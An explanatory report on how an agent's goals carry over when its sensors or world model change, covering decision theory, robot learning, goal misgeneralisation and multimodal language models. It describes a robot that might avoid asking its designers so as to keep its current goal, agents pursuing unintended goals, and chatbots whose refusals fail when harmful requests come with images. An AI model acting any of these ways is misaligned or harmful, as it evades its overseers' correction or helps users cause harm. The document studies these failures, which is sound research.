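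The two studies interpret the remaining agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues regard it as local structure. Koepke and colleagues reply that it is still coarse, because the neighbourhoods covered about 1% of a small collection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some compare neighbours' identities and others compare distances.

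Other evidence favours convergence. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched images to language without paired examples, and 2026 work by Gupta and colleagues that found a simple geometric map between models trained independently on several kinds of data. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories.

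Their own results on a standard set of labelled photographs are less one-sided than the drop from 1.35 neighbours to 0.08 suggests. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between two vision models. The vision–language agreement was 83–92% as high by a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between images, but only 51–58% as high by one that ranks the similarity of every pair of images. Within single categories, the second measure gave 77–85%, so the models share a fair amount of detail about things of the same kind.

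For the larder robot, this makes it likely that a network trained on a new sense would separate milk from bricks, if that sense can detect the difference. It is less clear that two such networks would agree on which of two cartons is more like a third. Because these studies compare separate networks, they don't show whether a single network keeps its old concepts when engineers retrain it with another sense.

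## What should the agent want where a new sensor draws a distinction its goal never made?

An agent can carry a concept over to its new model intact and still not know what to want. Suppose the larder robot's new model contains "milk", as the old one did, and the designers wrote that milk counts as 1. With the smell sensor, the robot can now tell fresh milk from sour, but the designers wrote nothing about the difference.

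### Copying, averaging and asking

The robot could copy the old value, so that fresh and sour milk both count as 1. De Blanc's translation gives this result in the larder, and copying the value is the most literal reading of what the designers wrote.

It could instead treat the old 1 as an average over the milk it used to expect. Before the upgrade, any milk on the shelf was fresh with probability 5/7 and sour with probability 2/7. If *F* and *S* are the new utilities of fresh and sour milk, then

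$$\tfrac57F+\tfrac27S=1.$$

Fresh milk counts as 1.4 if sour milk counts as 0, and as 1.28 if sour milk counts as 0.3. Copying the old value of 1 to both also satisfies the equation, so averaging can't determine either value until someone supplies the other. This approach makes the old utility an average of the new ones, which reverses de Blanc's rule, where each new utility is an average of old ones and nothing can score above 1.

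Or the robot could treat the question as open and ask its designers.

The choice matters when the scale reads "full" and there is no smell of fresh milk. The shelf then holds sour milk with probability 2/3 and a brick with probability 1/3. Suppose a trip to the shop always yields fresh milk but lowers the agent's utility by 0.6.

| How the robot values milk | Fresh | Sour | Stay at home | Go to the shop |
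|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Averaging, with sour milk at 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A robot that copies stays at home, and one that averages goes to the shop. A robot that considers the two rows equally likely to be what its designers want expects 0.60 from going and 0.33 from staying. If it asks first and then does whatever suits the answer, it expects 0.73, so it should ask if the question costs less than 0.13. (Adding up scores from two utility functions requires a common scale. Here the cost of the trip provides one, because it is the same in both rows.)

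A robot certain that copying is right has no reason to ask. It might even avoid the question, because an answer of "sour milk counts as 0" would send it to the shop to get 0.40 when, by its present goal, it could get 0.67 at home. Designers who want the robot to ask therefore have to make it uncertain about its goal from the start.

Averaging also has odd results. If half the milk had been sour before the upgrade, setting sour milk to 0 would put fresh milk at 2, and it is hard to see why fresh milk should be worth more because milk used to go off more often. Averaging also preserves the expected value of the larder as it was, 0.7, but not the value of every old action. Suppose a trip to the shop counts as −1.2. The old robot would not have gone to restock an empty shelf, because milk counted as only 1, but the new one would go, because the shop sells only fresh milk, which now counts as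 1.4.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists and philosophers call it "awareness growth" when an agent starts to consider possibilities it hadn't considered before. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because it rules out some possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest, but never adds new ones.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite process. They define a state as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Awareness can then grow in two ways:

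- **A new consequence adds states.** With three consequences there are nine states, the original four and five more. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could allow for reaching India or sinking but not for finding an unknown continent.
- **A new act refines states.** With three acts and two consequences there are eight states, because each of the original four splits according to what the new act would do. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new way to bring about consequences, such as electricity and explosions, that people already knew.

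At every level of awareness, the decision-maker must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. For example, preferences must be complete and transitive, and mixing two options with the same third option must not change their order. Three more axioms link one level of awareness to the next. First, the ranking of lotteries over old consequences must stay the same. Second, when the decision-maker discovers a new consequence, two acts that agree in all the new states must keep their ranking. Third, when the decision-maker discovers a new act, a choice that depended on two old states must come out the same way when it depends on the two groups of finer states that replaced them.

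Karni and Vierø prove that these axioms hold exactly when the decision-maker maximises expected utility at each level, the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old consequences, and the probabilities of any two old states *s* and *s′* keep their ratio:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}.$$

When states split, the same holds for the groups of finer states that replace *s* and *s′*. Suppose the larder robot realises there might be a jug of water on the shelf and gives that a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of the four old states then shrink to 0.45, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.18. The theorem doesn't determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either. Their axioms also don't determine the utility of a new consequence, since they constrain only how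 the old ones rank.

Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version, in which discovering a new consequence can also rule out some of the old states.

### When an outcome splits

None of this covers the smell sensor, because Karni and Vierø allow new consequences to be added but never allow an old one to split. The sensor splits "milk", one of the things the robot's designers valued, into two consequences.

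Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, does allow outcomes to split. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Savage's theorem assumes a fixed list of states and outcomes. Dietrich lets both lists change, in how finely they divide the possibilities and in how many they include, and adapts Savage's six axioms. They turn out to be equivalent to expected utility maximisation with three rules for revision. The utilities of outcomes that survive the change may only be rescaled:

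$$U_{\text{new}}(x)=a\,U_{\text{old}}(x)+b,\qquad a>0.$$

The probabilities of surviving events keep their ratios. There must also be enough events, such as runs of coin tosses, whose probabilities don't depend on how the agent describes the world.

In the larder example, the new sensor leaves the brick and the bare shelf as single outcomes, so the agent must still value them equally. It splits "milk" into fresh and sour, and the rules allow the agent to value fresh milk at 1 and sour milk at 0, or both at 5, or both below a brick. Dietrich points out that an agent satisfying all six axioms can value a merged outcome more highly than either of its parts.

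Dietrich also defines a stricter "classical" agent, whose utility for a coarse outcome is always an average, the expected utility of the finer outcomes inside it. Dietrich offers this agent as a benchmark but doubts that it is realistic, because someone who has never thought of a distinction can hardly have averaged over it. The classical agent makes more sense as a model of someone who could have thought of the finer outcomes but didn't bother. The larder's designers surely knew that milk goes sour, so this may describe them.

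But the designers may instead have valued the coarse outcome by its best or worst case, as some agents in Dietrich's examples do. If they were picturing a fresh bottle when they wrote 1, fresh milk should count as 1 and sour milk as less, which violates the averaging equation. This seems at least as likely as averaging, and nothing in the robot's old model would show which they did.

### Counterexamples

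Even the rule about probabilities has exceptions. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it fails whenever a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. They give three cases:

1. Physicists of the nineteenth century had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Special relativity was a new theory to them, and once they had considered and accepted it, those opinions changed relative to one another.
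2. You see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, going into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. A friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship.
3. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It occurs to you that its language could be easy or hard. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely.

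The film is the most relevant case for a new sensor, because it only divides up old possibilities. Similarly, if the robot learns that milk goes sour and remembers that its owner throws sour milk out, it should suspect that a larder shelf that has been full for a month holds a brick rather than milk.

Defenders of the rule could deny that "thriller" expresses the same proposition before and after the discovery. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this saves the rule but leaves it giving little guidance in ordinary cases. Defenders could also call the film case a correction of sloppy reasoning, since you already knew what the owner was like. But you couldn't have drawn the inference before you thought of language as a way for a film to be easy or hard. Finally, they could divide the change into two steps, awareness growth that preserves the ratios and then ordinary learning that alters them.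 Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because nothing happens between the two for you to learn from.

They also reject a weaker rule, which says that your old probabilities should stay the same given that one of the possibilities you had already thought of is true. When a discovery only divides old possibilities, that condition is certain to hold, so the rule leaves every old probability unchanged and fails in the film case too. They accept that reverse Bayesianism may be right in the restricted settings economists designed it for, and suggest that it holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

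Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, doubts that any formal restriction can repair the rule, because two cases with the same structure can call for different revisions. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord who lives in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in each case, the natural revisions are:

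| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob remain equally likely to be singing, so it becomes more likely that a tenant is singing. In the coin example, heads and tails remain equally likely, and only the lion loses probability. In 2017 the philosopher Richard Bradley defended a general form of reverse Bayesianism that applies to every pair of old propositions. It would keep "a tenant" as likely as "Bob" and "tails" as likely as "lion", which leaves no probability for the other tenant or for Stonehenge.

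Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant at Bob's home if it looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had often stayed in his cosy flat and never heard of anyone else living there. The possibility hadn't crossed your mind in either case, so the difference must come from something other than the possibilities you were aware of.

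*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) returns to the idea of two stages, arguing that Mahtani's cases show philosophers need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how belief should extend to it. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism against critics who say it would need defective "catch-all" propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of". De Canson argues that these propositions aren't defective, and that becoming more aware means being able to discern more, which is a good description of what a new sensor does. But even if the robot had always given some probability to "a kind of milk I can't yet distinguish", someone would still have to decide what that kind was worth.

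The debate has concentrated on belief. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of those values to others. But Mahtani's argument seems to apply to values too. In the designers' minds, "milk" and "fresh milk" may have been as interchangeable as "tails" and "lion" were in yours. The value of 1 could belong to either. The structure of the old model can't settle which, so the robot would have to find out from the designers how they would react to a glass of sour milk.

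### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The designers could settle the larder case quickly. Yudkowsky gives harder cases, in which redrawing a category means deciding what matters. An agent that wants diamonds and has learned about neutrons will find that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have eight neutrons instead of the usual six. They form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but are heavier, and over thousands of years they decay into nitrogen. The agent's original goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

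If the agent copies its old score for carbon to each isotope, carbon-14 counts as much as ordinary carbon. If it only has to keep the average score at 1, its score for carbon-14 is hardly constrained, because only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14. The agent could score carbon-14 at 0 and leave ordinary carbon almost exactly at 1. It could also score carbon-14 at a million and ordinary carbon at about 0.999999, and then try to make as much carbon-14 as possible. The average depends on how rare carbon-14 is now, and an agent that can manufacture things may make it more common.

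Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone we should care about a great deal. People used to deal mostly with whole human minds and with things that clearly weren't minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can see that a chimpanzee has many of those parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. They could know all this and still disagree about whether it is a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities must either include or exclude chimpanzees, and so makes a moral decision, perhaps without noticing. Averaging doesn't help here either, because the agent would first have to know whether the old category included chimpanzees, which is the point in dispute.

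Yudkowsky suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the borderline cases by asking how the agent would carry its goal over to nuclear physics if carbon had only one isotope. A method that solved this simpler problem could attach the goal to ordinary carbon and identify carbon-14 as something to ask about. With such a method, the larder robot would pursue fresh milk with confidence and leave open only whether sour milk counts.

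### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky has also proposed a general approach to such discoveries, which he calls "rescuing" the utility function. If you value heat and then learn that it is the disordered motion of particles rather than a basic ingredient of the world, you should value that motion. He recommends the same approach for free will and for people. On this view, someone who despairs on learning that people consist of atoms is making the same kind of mistake as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon.

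This advice is sensible for heat, which has one obvious successor. It gives less guidance when an old concept has two successors, such as fresh milk and sour milk, because the designers could have valued either or both.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory and ethics, is less confident that human values can be rescued. In 2012 he described a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goal refers to everyday objects, so when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the goal no longer applies to anything and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat ourselves, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, and our values seem to be about those. We avoid the robot's problem by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics only when we need it, so we never have to decide which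 movements of particles count as pain.

Dai doubts that this would still work if people could copy themselves or merge into group minds. Evolution put our models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate our values into a better model. Most people would reject an arbitrary translation, so Dai thinks nihilism deserves more consideration than it usually gets. But someone unsure what selfishness would mean for a person with a thousand copies can still know that a burn hurts, so the difficulty of translating some values isn't a good reason to give up the rest.

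### Asking, and what to do when nobody answers

Asking the designers is the best of the three responses when they are available and their answer would affect what the agent does. A good sensor draws far more distinctions than anyone would want to discuss, but most don't affect any decision. For example, if a trip to the shop carried a penalty of 1.5, the robot would stay at home under either row of the first table, so it could put off asking.

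The designers' answer can depend on how the agent words the question. Dietrich notes that people may think "war" is likely but think it unlikely that either country will attack the other, because they haven't connected the two. Designers could likewise confirm that milk is worth 1, then score fresh milk as 1 and sour milk as 0, which averages to about 0.71. Their scores for fresh and sour milk are probably the better guide, since they gave them with the distinction in mind. The designers may have no settled opinion about chimpanzees and may form one only as they answer. The agent would then be taking part in a moral decision, and its description of chimpanzees could influence the result.

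The agent also has to recognise its designers. This was already a problem for the diamond maximiser, and a change of senses can cause it too. A robot that knows its designers by their faces can no longer recognise them once engineers replace its camera with a microphone. The designers could prevent this by talking in front of the camera before the engineers remove it, so that the robot learns which voice goes with which face.

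If nobody can answer, the robot can do whatever is best under every plausible reading. With a trip at 0.6 and a bare shelf, it should buy milk whether or not sour milk counts. When the readings disagree, it can weigh them, as in the calculation that favoured the shop by 0.60 to 0.33, and choose steps it can undo. For example, it might buy fresh milk but keep the sour milk in case someone wants it for baking. But that calculation only assumed even odds, and for a question like the one about chimpanzees, it is hard to see where better odds would come from.

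Steele and Stefánsson argue that agents can expect to become more aware even though they can't predict what they will become aware of. Designers who expect an upgrade could therefore settle some new distinctions in advance by recording why they want milk as well as that they want it. If they record that the milk is for the children's cereal, the agent can infer that it shouldn't be sour, even though nobody mentioned sourness.

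## Do trained robots keep their tasks when they are given touch or force sensing?

Many robots already take tasks in ordinary words, and engineers have tested what happens when such a robot gains a new sense. A person demonstrates tasks while the new sensor is running, and the robot learns to imitate the demonstrations. Afterwards, a robot can do its old tasks at least as well as before, provided that the engineers keep including the old demonstrations in the training. This is good evidence of stable behaviour, but it doesn't show that the robot still has the same goal.

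### Getting a robot to use the new sense

In *Beyond Sight*, Jones, Mees and colleagues (2025) started with Octo, a general-purpose policy that had learned to control robots mainly from camera images. They fitted a robot arm with a microphone and touch sensors on both fingers, then recorded 26,866 demonstrations of picking an object off a tray, picking one out of a paper shopping bag, or pressing one of six buttons that play different sounds.

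If engineers just continue training a policy like Octo on such demonstrations, it relies on the cameras and ignores the new sensors, which is a common problem. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2027), a survey of touch in robots, describes researchers who hide or blur the camera images during training so that the policy has to use touch.

Jones and colleagues got Octo to use the new sensors by relating every sense to language. Their training minimises the sum of three errors:

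$$L=L_{\text{act}}+L_{\text{gen}}+L_{\text{con}}.$$

The first, *L*<sub>act</sub>, measures how far the robot's actions are from the demonstrator's. The second, *L*<sub>gen</sub>, measures how badly the network reproduces the instruction from the sensor readings, using each combination of senses in turn. The third, *L*<sub>con</sub>, is small when the network represents a set of readings as similar to the matching instruction and different from other instructions. To do well on the last two, the network has to learn which touch readings go with "squishy" and which sounds go with "piano".

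A goal given in words can work with several senses because a word like "squishy" names a property of the object without specifying a sensor. If someone tells the robot to "grab the round object that feels squishy" when a foam ball and a crumpled paper ball are on the tray, sight narrows the choice to the two balls, and touch can tell them apart. In another test, the robot pressed an unfamiliar blue button, described the sound in words, and used that description as its next instruction. It then had to find the familiar button that played the same sound.

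Jones and colleagues report success rates more than 20% higher than those of the comparison policies. But a version of Octo trained on the same tasks with vision alone did nearly as well on the tray and the buttons. Touch helped most in the bag, where the cameras could see little. When objects in the bag looked alike, the robot reached the right one in 30% of trials, and in 55% when it was also given a description of how that object felt. The description raised the rate of grasping the object only from 25% to 30%.

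The words are only as precise as the labeling of the demonstrations. If the labelers wrote "milk" for both fresh and sour milk, a larder robot trained this way would connect both smells to the word.

A new sense can also make a robot worse at some tasks. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies on six simulated tasks, giving each policy 50 demonstrations per task. π<sub>0.5</sub>, a policy without touch, succeeded in 46.3% of trials, while two policies with touch averaged 41.8% and 45.2%. Both policies with touch did better than π<sub>0.5</sub> at inserting a tube (56% and 72%, against 34%) but worse at lifting a can (15% and 26%, against 59%).

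Yang and colleagues' own design processes touch in a separate part of the network, which also learns to predict future touch readings. It averaged 77.5% and beat π<sub>0.5</sub> on all six tasks, so adding touch does not necessarily hurt performance. However, it was trained on demonstrations with touch data for every task it was tested on. Jones and colleagues also tested only the tasks in their new demonstrations, so neither study shows whether a robot can still do the tasks it learned before it got the new sensors.

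### Old tasks after a force sensor

In *Multisensory Continual Learning*, Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to add a sensor while preserving the old tasks. They first trained a policy on 1,271 demonstrations of 21 tasks, using cameras but no force readings. Then they added readings from force sensors on both fingers and continued training with 434 demonstrations of five other tasks, such as wiping a drawing off a vase.

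Their method, MuSe, has three main components:

- **Two entry points for force.** The force readings enter the network at the start, alongside the images, and again in its middle layers.
- **Prediction.** The network learns to predict future images and forces as well as the robot's next actions.
- **Experience replay.** The engineers keep mixing the old demonstrations into the training. These come without force readings, so the network receives a marker for "no reading" instead.

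On the new tasks, the robot scored 11.5 out of 15 at wiping the vase and inserted pegs in 13 of 15 trials, compared with 5 and 9 for a version without force sensing. The earlier training also helped, since the same network trained from scratch on only the new demonstrations scored 8 at wiping and inserted pegs in 6 trials.

The old tasks test more directly whether an upgrade preserves anything. Scores can include half points because partly erased drawings earned partial credit.

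| Old task | Before the upgrade, vision only | With force and replay | With force, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 8.5/15 | 12.5/15 | 0.5/15 |
| Inserting pegs | 8/15 | 10/15 | 2/15 |
| Picking and placing objects | 5.5/10 | 6.5/10 | 5.5/10 |

Without replay, the robot lost almost all of its ability to wipe the whiteboard, a drop far too large to be due to chance. It also tried to twist rectangular pegs into their holes, a technique from the new tasks that works only for round pegs. It did as well as before at picking and placing, perhaps because the new tasks included similar ones, such as putting a can in a bowl.

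With replay, the robot's total score on the old tasks rose from 22 to 29 out of 40. Some of that gain could be luck, given so few trials, but the robot's force predictions plausibly contributed. It uses them to decide how stiffly to hold its arm, which matters when it presses a wiper against a surface. When Clark and colleagues turned this adjustment off, the vase-wiping score fell from 11.5 to 8.

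The robot had no force readings from the old tasks to learn from, but it could still partly predict them. Its average prediction error on those tasks was 8.4, compared with 12.4 without replay. Another design, which used replay but didn't learn to predict future images, had an error of 18.3 and scored only 6.5 at wiping the whiteboard and 5 at inserting pegs. This suggests that replay isn't always enough, although the two designs may already have differed in skill before the upgrade.

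Replay also requires engineers to keep the old demonstrations, which Clark and colleagues acknowledge isn't always possible. They tested only one kind of new sensor and leave touch, sound, depth and combinations of sensors to later work.

### Replacing one touch sensor with another

Replacing a sensor is harder because the old readings stop, so the robot needs some way to relate the new readings to the old. In *UniForce*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this by putting different touch sensors on a gripper's two fingers and having it squeeze an object. When nothing is moving, the forces on the two fingers are almost equal and opposite, so both sensors are responding to the same force. They trained an encoder to give both sensors' readings the same internal code. This took less than 30 minutes of squeezing for each pair of sensors, and nobody had to measure the force.

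They used three sensors. GelSight and TacTip each contain a camera that tracks marks inside a soft skin, while uSkin detects movement magnetically at 16 points. They trained the encoder on all three, froze it and connected it to π<sub>0.5</sub>, which then learned to wipe a whiteboard with TacTip. Then they swapped the sensor without retraining anything and ran 20 trials in each condition.

| Senses | Successful trials |
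|---|---|
| Vision only | 20% |
| Vision and TacTip, used in training | 50% |
| Vision and GelSight, swapped in | 45% |
| Vision and uSkin, swapped in | 60% |

The differences between the three touch sensors are small enough to be chance, so the policy seems to have kept working after both replacements. But while the policy was new to GelSight and uSkin, the encoder had already been trained on them, using the kind of paired readings that the larder robot would lack if the smell sensor simply replaced its scale.

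The direction of the swap may also matter. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate force from one sensor's codes and tried it on the others. They scored it by *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Across the three directions of force, *R*² was between 0.62 and 0.83 going from TacTip to GelSight, but always negative going from uSkin to TacTip. They attribute the negative scores to uSkin's much lower resolution. They tested the wiping policy only on swaps away from TacTip, so a policy trained with uSkin might not do as well after an upgrade to a finer sensor.

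### Translating new observations into old ones

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have looked for more general ways to adapt a policy to new observations. They often divide an agent into an encoder, which turns observations into a code, and a controller, which chooses actions based on that code. One agent's controller usually can't use another agent's encoder, because the two encoders learn different codes for the same scene.

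Relative representations avoid this by describing each scene through its similarity to a fixed set of reference scenes, called anchors. If *x* is the code for the current scene and *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>K</sub>* are the codes for the anchors, the controller receives

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\ldots,\cos(x,a_K)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for codes that point in the same direction. Two encoders with different codes can still agree on which anchors a scene resembles. *R3L* (2024) applied this to reinforcement learning, so that a controller could use an unfamiliar encoder without further training. The anchors' own codes keep changing while an agent learns, a difficulty that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes as having to stabilise a moving target.

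Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, connect one trained agent's encoder to another's controller. They calculate a simple map from one agent's codes to the other's, using pairs of anchors that show the same situation in two visual styles. In a car-racing game, scores ranged from 626 to 859 with the map and were usually below 200 without it. Relative representations scored about as well in most cases, but as low as 268 when the task was to drive slowly. The map worked much less well in a spacecraft-landing game, where Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight mismatch between codes can cause a crash.

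All these methods need paired observations of the same situation. So does *UniLatent* (2026), which trains one robot's encoder to match another's on paired images so that a policy can move between the robots. Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, manage without pairs and without rewards in the new setting. They assume that some "undo map" *U* turns each new observation back into the old one:

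$$\phi_{\text{old}}(s)=U(\phi_{\text{new}}(s)),$$

where φ(*s*) is what the agent observes in state *s*. To find *U*, they carry out the same sequences of actions with the old observations and with the new ones. They then adjust *U* until the translated observations have the same averages and spread as the old ones at each step. The agent can then apply its old policy to the translated observations.

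Mahajan and colleagues tested this with ten times as many sensor readings, with colour images in place of grey ones, and with camera images in place of direct measurements of a cart and pole. In each case the agent needed far less experience than one learning from scratch. It also did better than two methods that received rewards in the new setting, including the fixed-predictor method of Sun and colleagues described earlier. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the experience required grows roughly in proportion to the number of new features if *U* is linear, the old task meets a further condition and the actions are varied enough. Learning from scratch requires an amount that grows exponentially in the worst case.

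When the designers add the smell sensor to the larder robot, an undo map exists, but it only discards the smell. If the smell sensor replaced the scale, no undo map would exist, because "no signal" can mean either a full shelf or an empty one.

An agent whose sensors change may need to recover only the quantity its goal depends on, which can be much easier to estimate than the whole state. *Reward as Observation* includes a cart-and-pole test of policies that choose actions from past rewards and actions. The researchers replaced the agent's direct measurements with camera images, then used 100,000 images to train a network to estimate the reward. A reward-based policy using these estimates scored 736, compared with 836 when it received the true rewards in the original setting. When they instead trained a network to estimate the five numbers that describe the cart and pole, an ordinary policy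 using those estimates scored 189, about the same as acting at random. However, someone still had to supply the correct rewards for the new images.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

MuSe's robot kept its old tasks in the sense that it still succeeded at them. The trials don't test whether it has a stable ranking, because each trial had one target result and the robot never had to choose between two. They also give little evidence about what its goal refers to, because a robot with the goal of removing the drawing and one with the goal of rubbing the board in the usual way could get the same score if every board has a drawing on it. Replay doesn't rule out the second goal either, because the old demonstrations fit both.

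Trained agents sometimes end up with the wrong one of two such goals. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues used the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that stayed skilful in new situations but pursued something their designers hadn't intended. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which agents learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

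The agents' sensors had not changed, and the two goals had simply never come apart in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which this can happen. Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. Let α be the share of training mazes in which "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for different behaviour, and suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and training gets within ε of the best possible score. If

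$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

a policy that always goes to the corner can pass as fully trained. For the larder robot, if bricks appear in 1% of training cases and training gets within 2% of the best score, the robot can end up with the goal of a full scale instead of milk. The same reasoning applies to tests after an upgrade. Fifteen successes out of fifteen don't distinguish between two goals if both would have led to success every time.

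Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the situations where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is greatest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, training moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum scores within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the mazes allowed in training. In their experiments, existing versions of this training led to less goal misgeneralisation than standard training but didn't always prevent it.

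Their method needs a correct reward in cases where the two goals differ, so it could help the larder robot with bricks but not with sour milk.

Retraining a robot for a new sensor is a second stage of training, and a goal from the first stage can outlast it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object each, and the other 96 then went through a second stage with a goal object that was usually different. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices by

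$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

In 89.7% of the held-out test pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen in training. After the second stage, they still placed some value on features of the first goal object, even when the second object didn't share them. If both objects were crosses, for example, the agents came to value the shape more, and they valued the second object's colour less than if the shapes had differed.

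A similar effect could matter after a sensor upgrade. If a full reading on the scale still coincides with success during retraining, the larder robot may learn to place little value on the smell of fresh milk. Brown and Young's agents had the same senses throughout, so this is only a prediction.

Their test of preferences could also show whether a robot ranks outcomes the same way after an upgrade. Engineers could offer the robot the same pairs of outcomes before and after adding a sensor and compare its scores. MuSe's wiping robot, for example, might choose between a clean whiteboard and one with a drawing on it. If it consistently went to the drawing before the upgrade but showed no consistent preference afterwards, its goal would probably have changed, even if it could still wipe a board just as well.

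## Do language models keep their trained refusals when they are given sight and hearing?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and have often done most of that training in text. Many chatbots can now also take in pictures and speech. In tests, a model that refuses a written request often fails to refuse the same request when part of it comes as a picture. These tests are much larger than the robot trials because researchers can give one model hundreds of requests in both forms.

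### How a language model gets a new sense

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next piece. To add sight, engineers attach an image encoder, a second network that turns a picture into vectors. A small network called a connector then converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Engineers can add hearing in much the same way, with an audio encoder.

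Giving a language model sight or hearing is sensor addition, because the model can still read text as before. It often involves some re-encoding too, since engineers may train the language model further so that it can use images. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), the resulting models typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training with images, partly because unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text.

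Some models learn from text and images together from the start, rather than gaining sight later. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists many recent models as natively multimodal, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. But if developers then mainly use written examples to teach such a model to refuse, its refusals still have to extend to images, which those examples didn't cover.

### The same request with a picture

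*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 972 harmful requests, each in two versions, one in text alone and one in text with an image. Two of the six models also compared the versions. GPT-5.4-mini judged that the intent was the same in 97% of the pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash judged that it was the same in 98%.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image | Fall in points |
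|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 42% | 1% | 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 4% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82% | 50% | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76% | 49% | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 57% | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 47% | 22 |

The first four are open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine, and their refusal rates fell by an average of 31.6 points. The models usually understood the requests they failed to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues sorted these answers, an average of 92% addressed the harmful request at least in part, and only 7% were off topic. The researchers seem to have sorted only a sample, because the percentages for LLaVA-NeXT are exact multiples of one-sixteenth, which don't fit a total of 933 unrefused requests.

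Another possible cause is the extra training that often comes with a new sense. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can make text models comply with more than half of the harmful requests in a test. This might help explain why LLaVA refuses so few written requests, but not why it refuses even fewer when they come with an image. Zhang and colleagues compared two channels of the upgraded models rather than each model before and after its upgrade, so their figures don't show how many of their original refusals the models kept.

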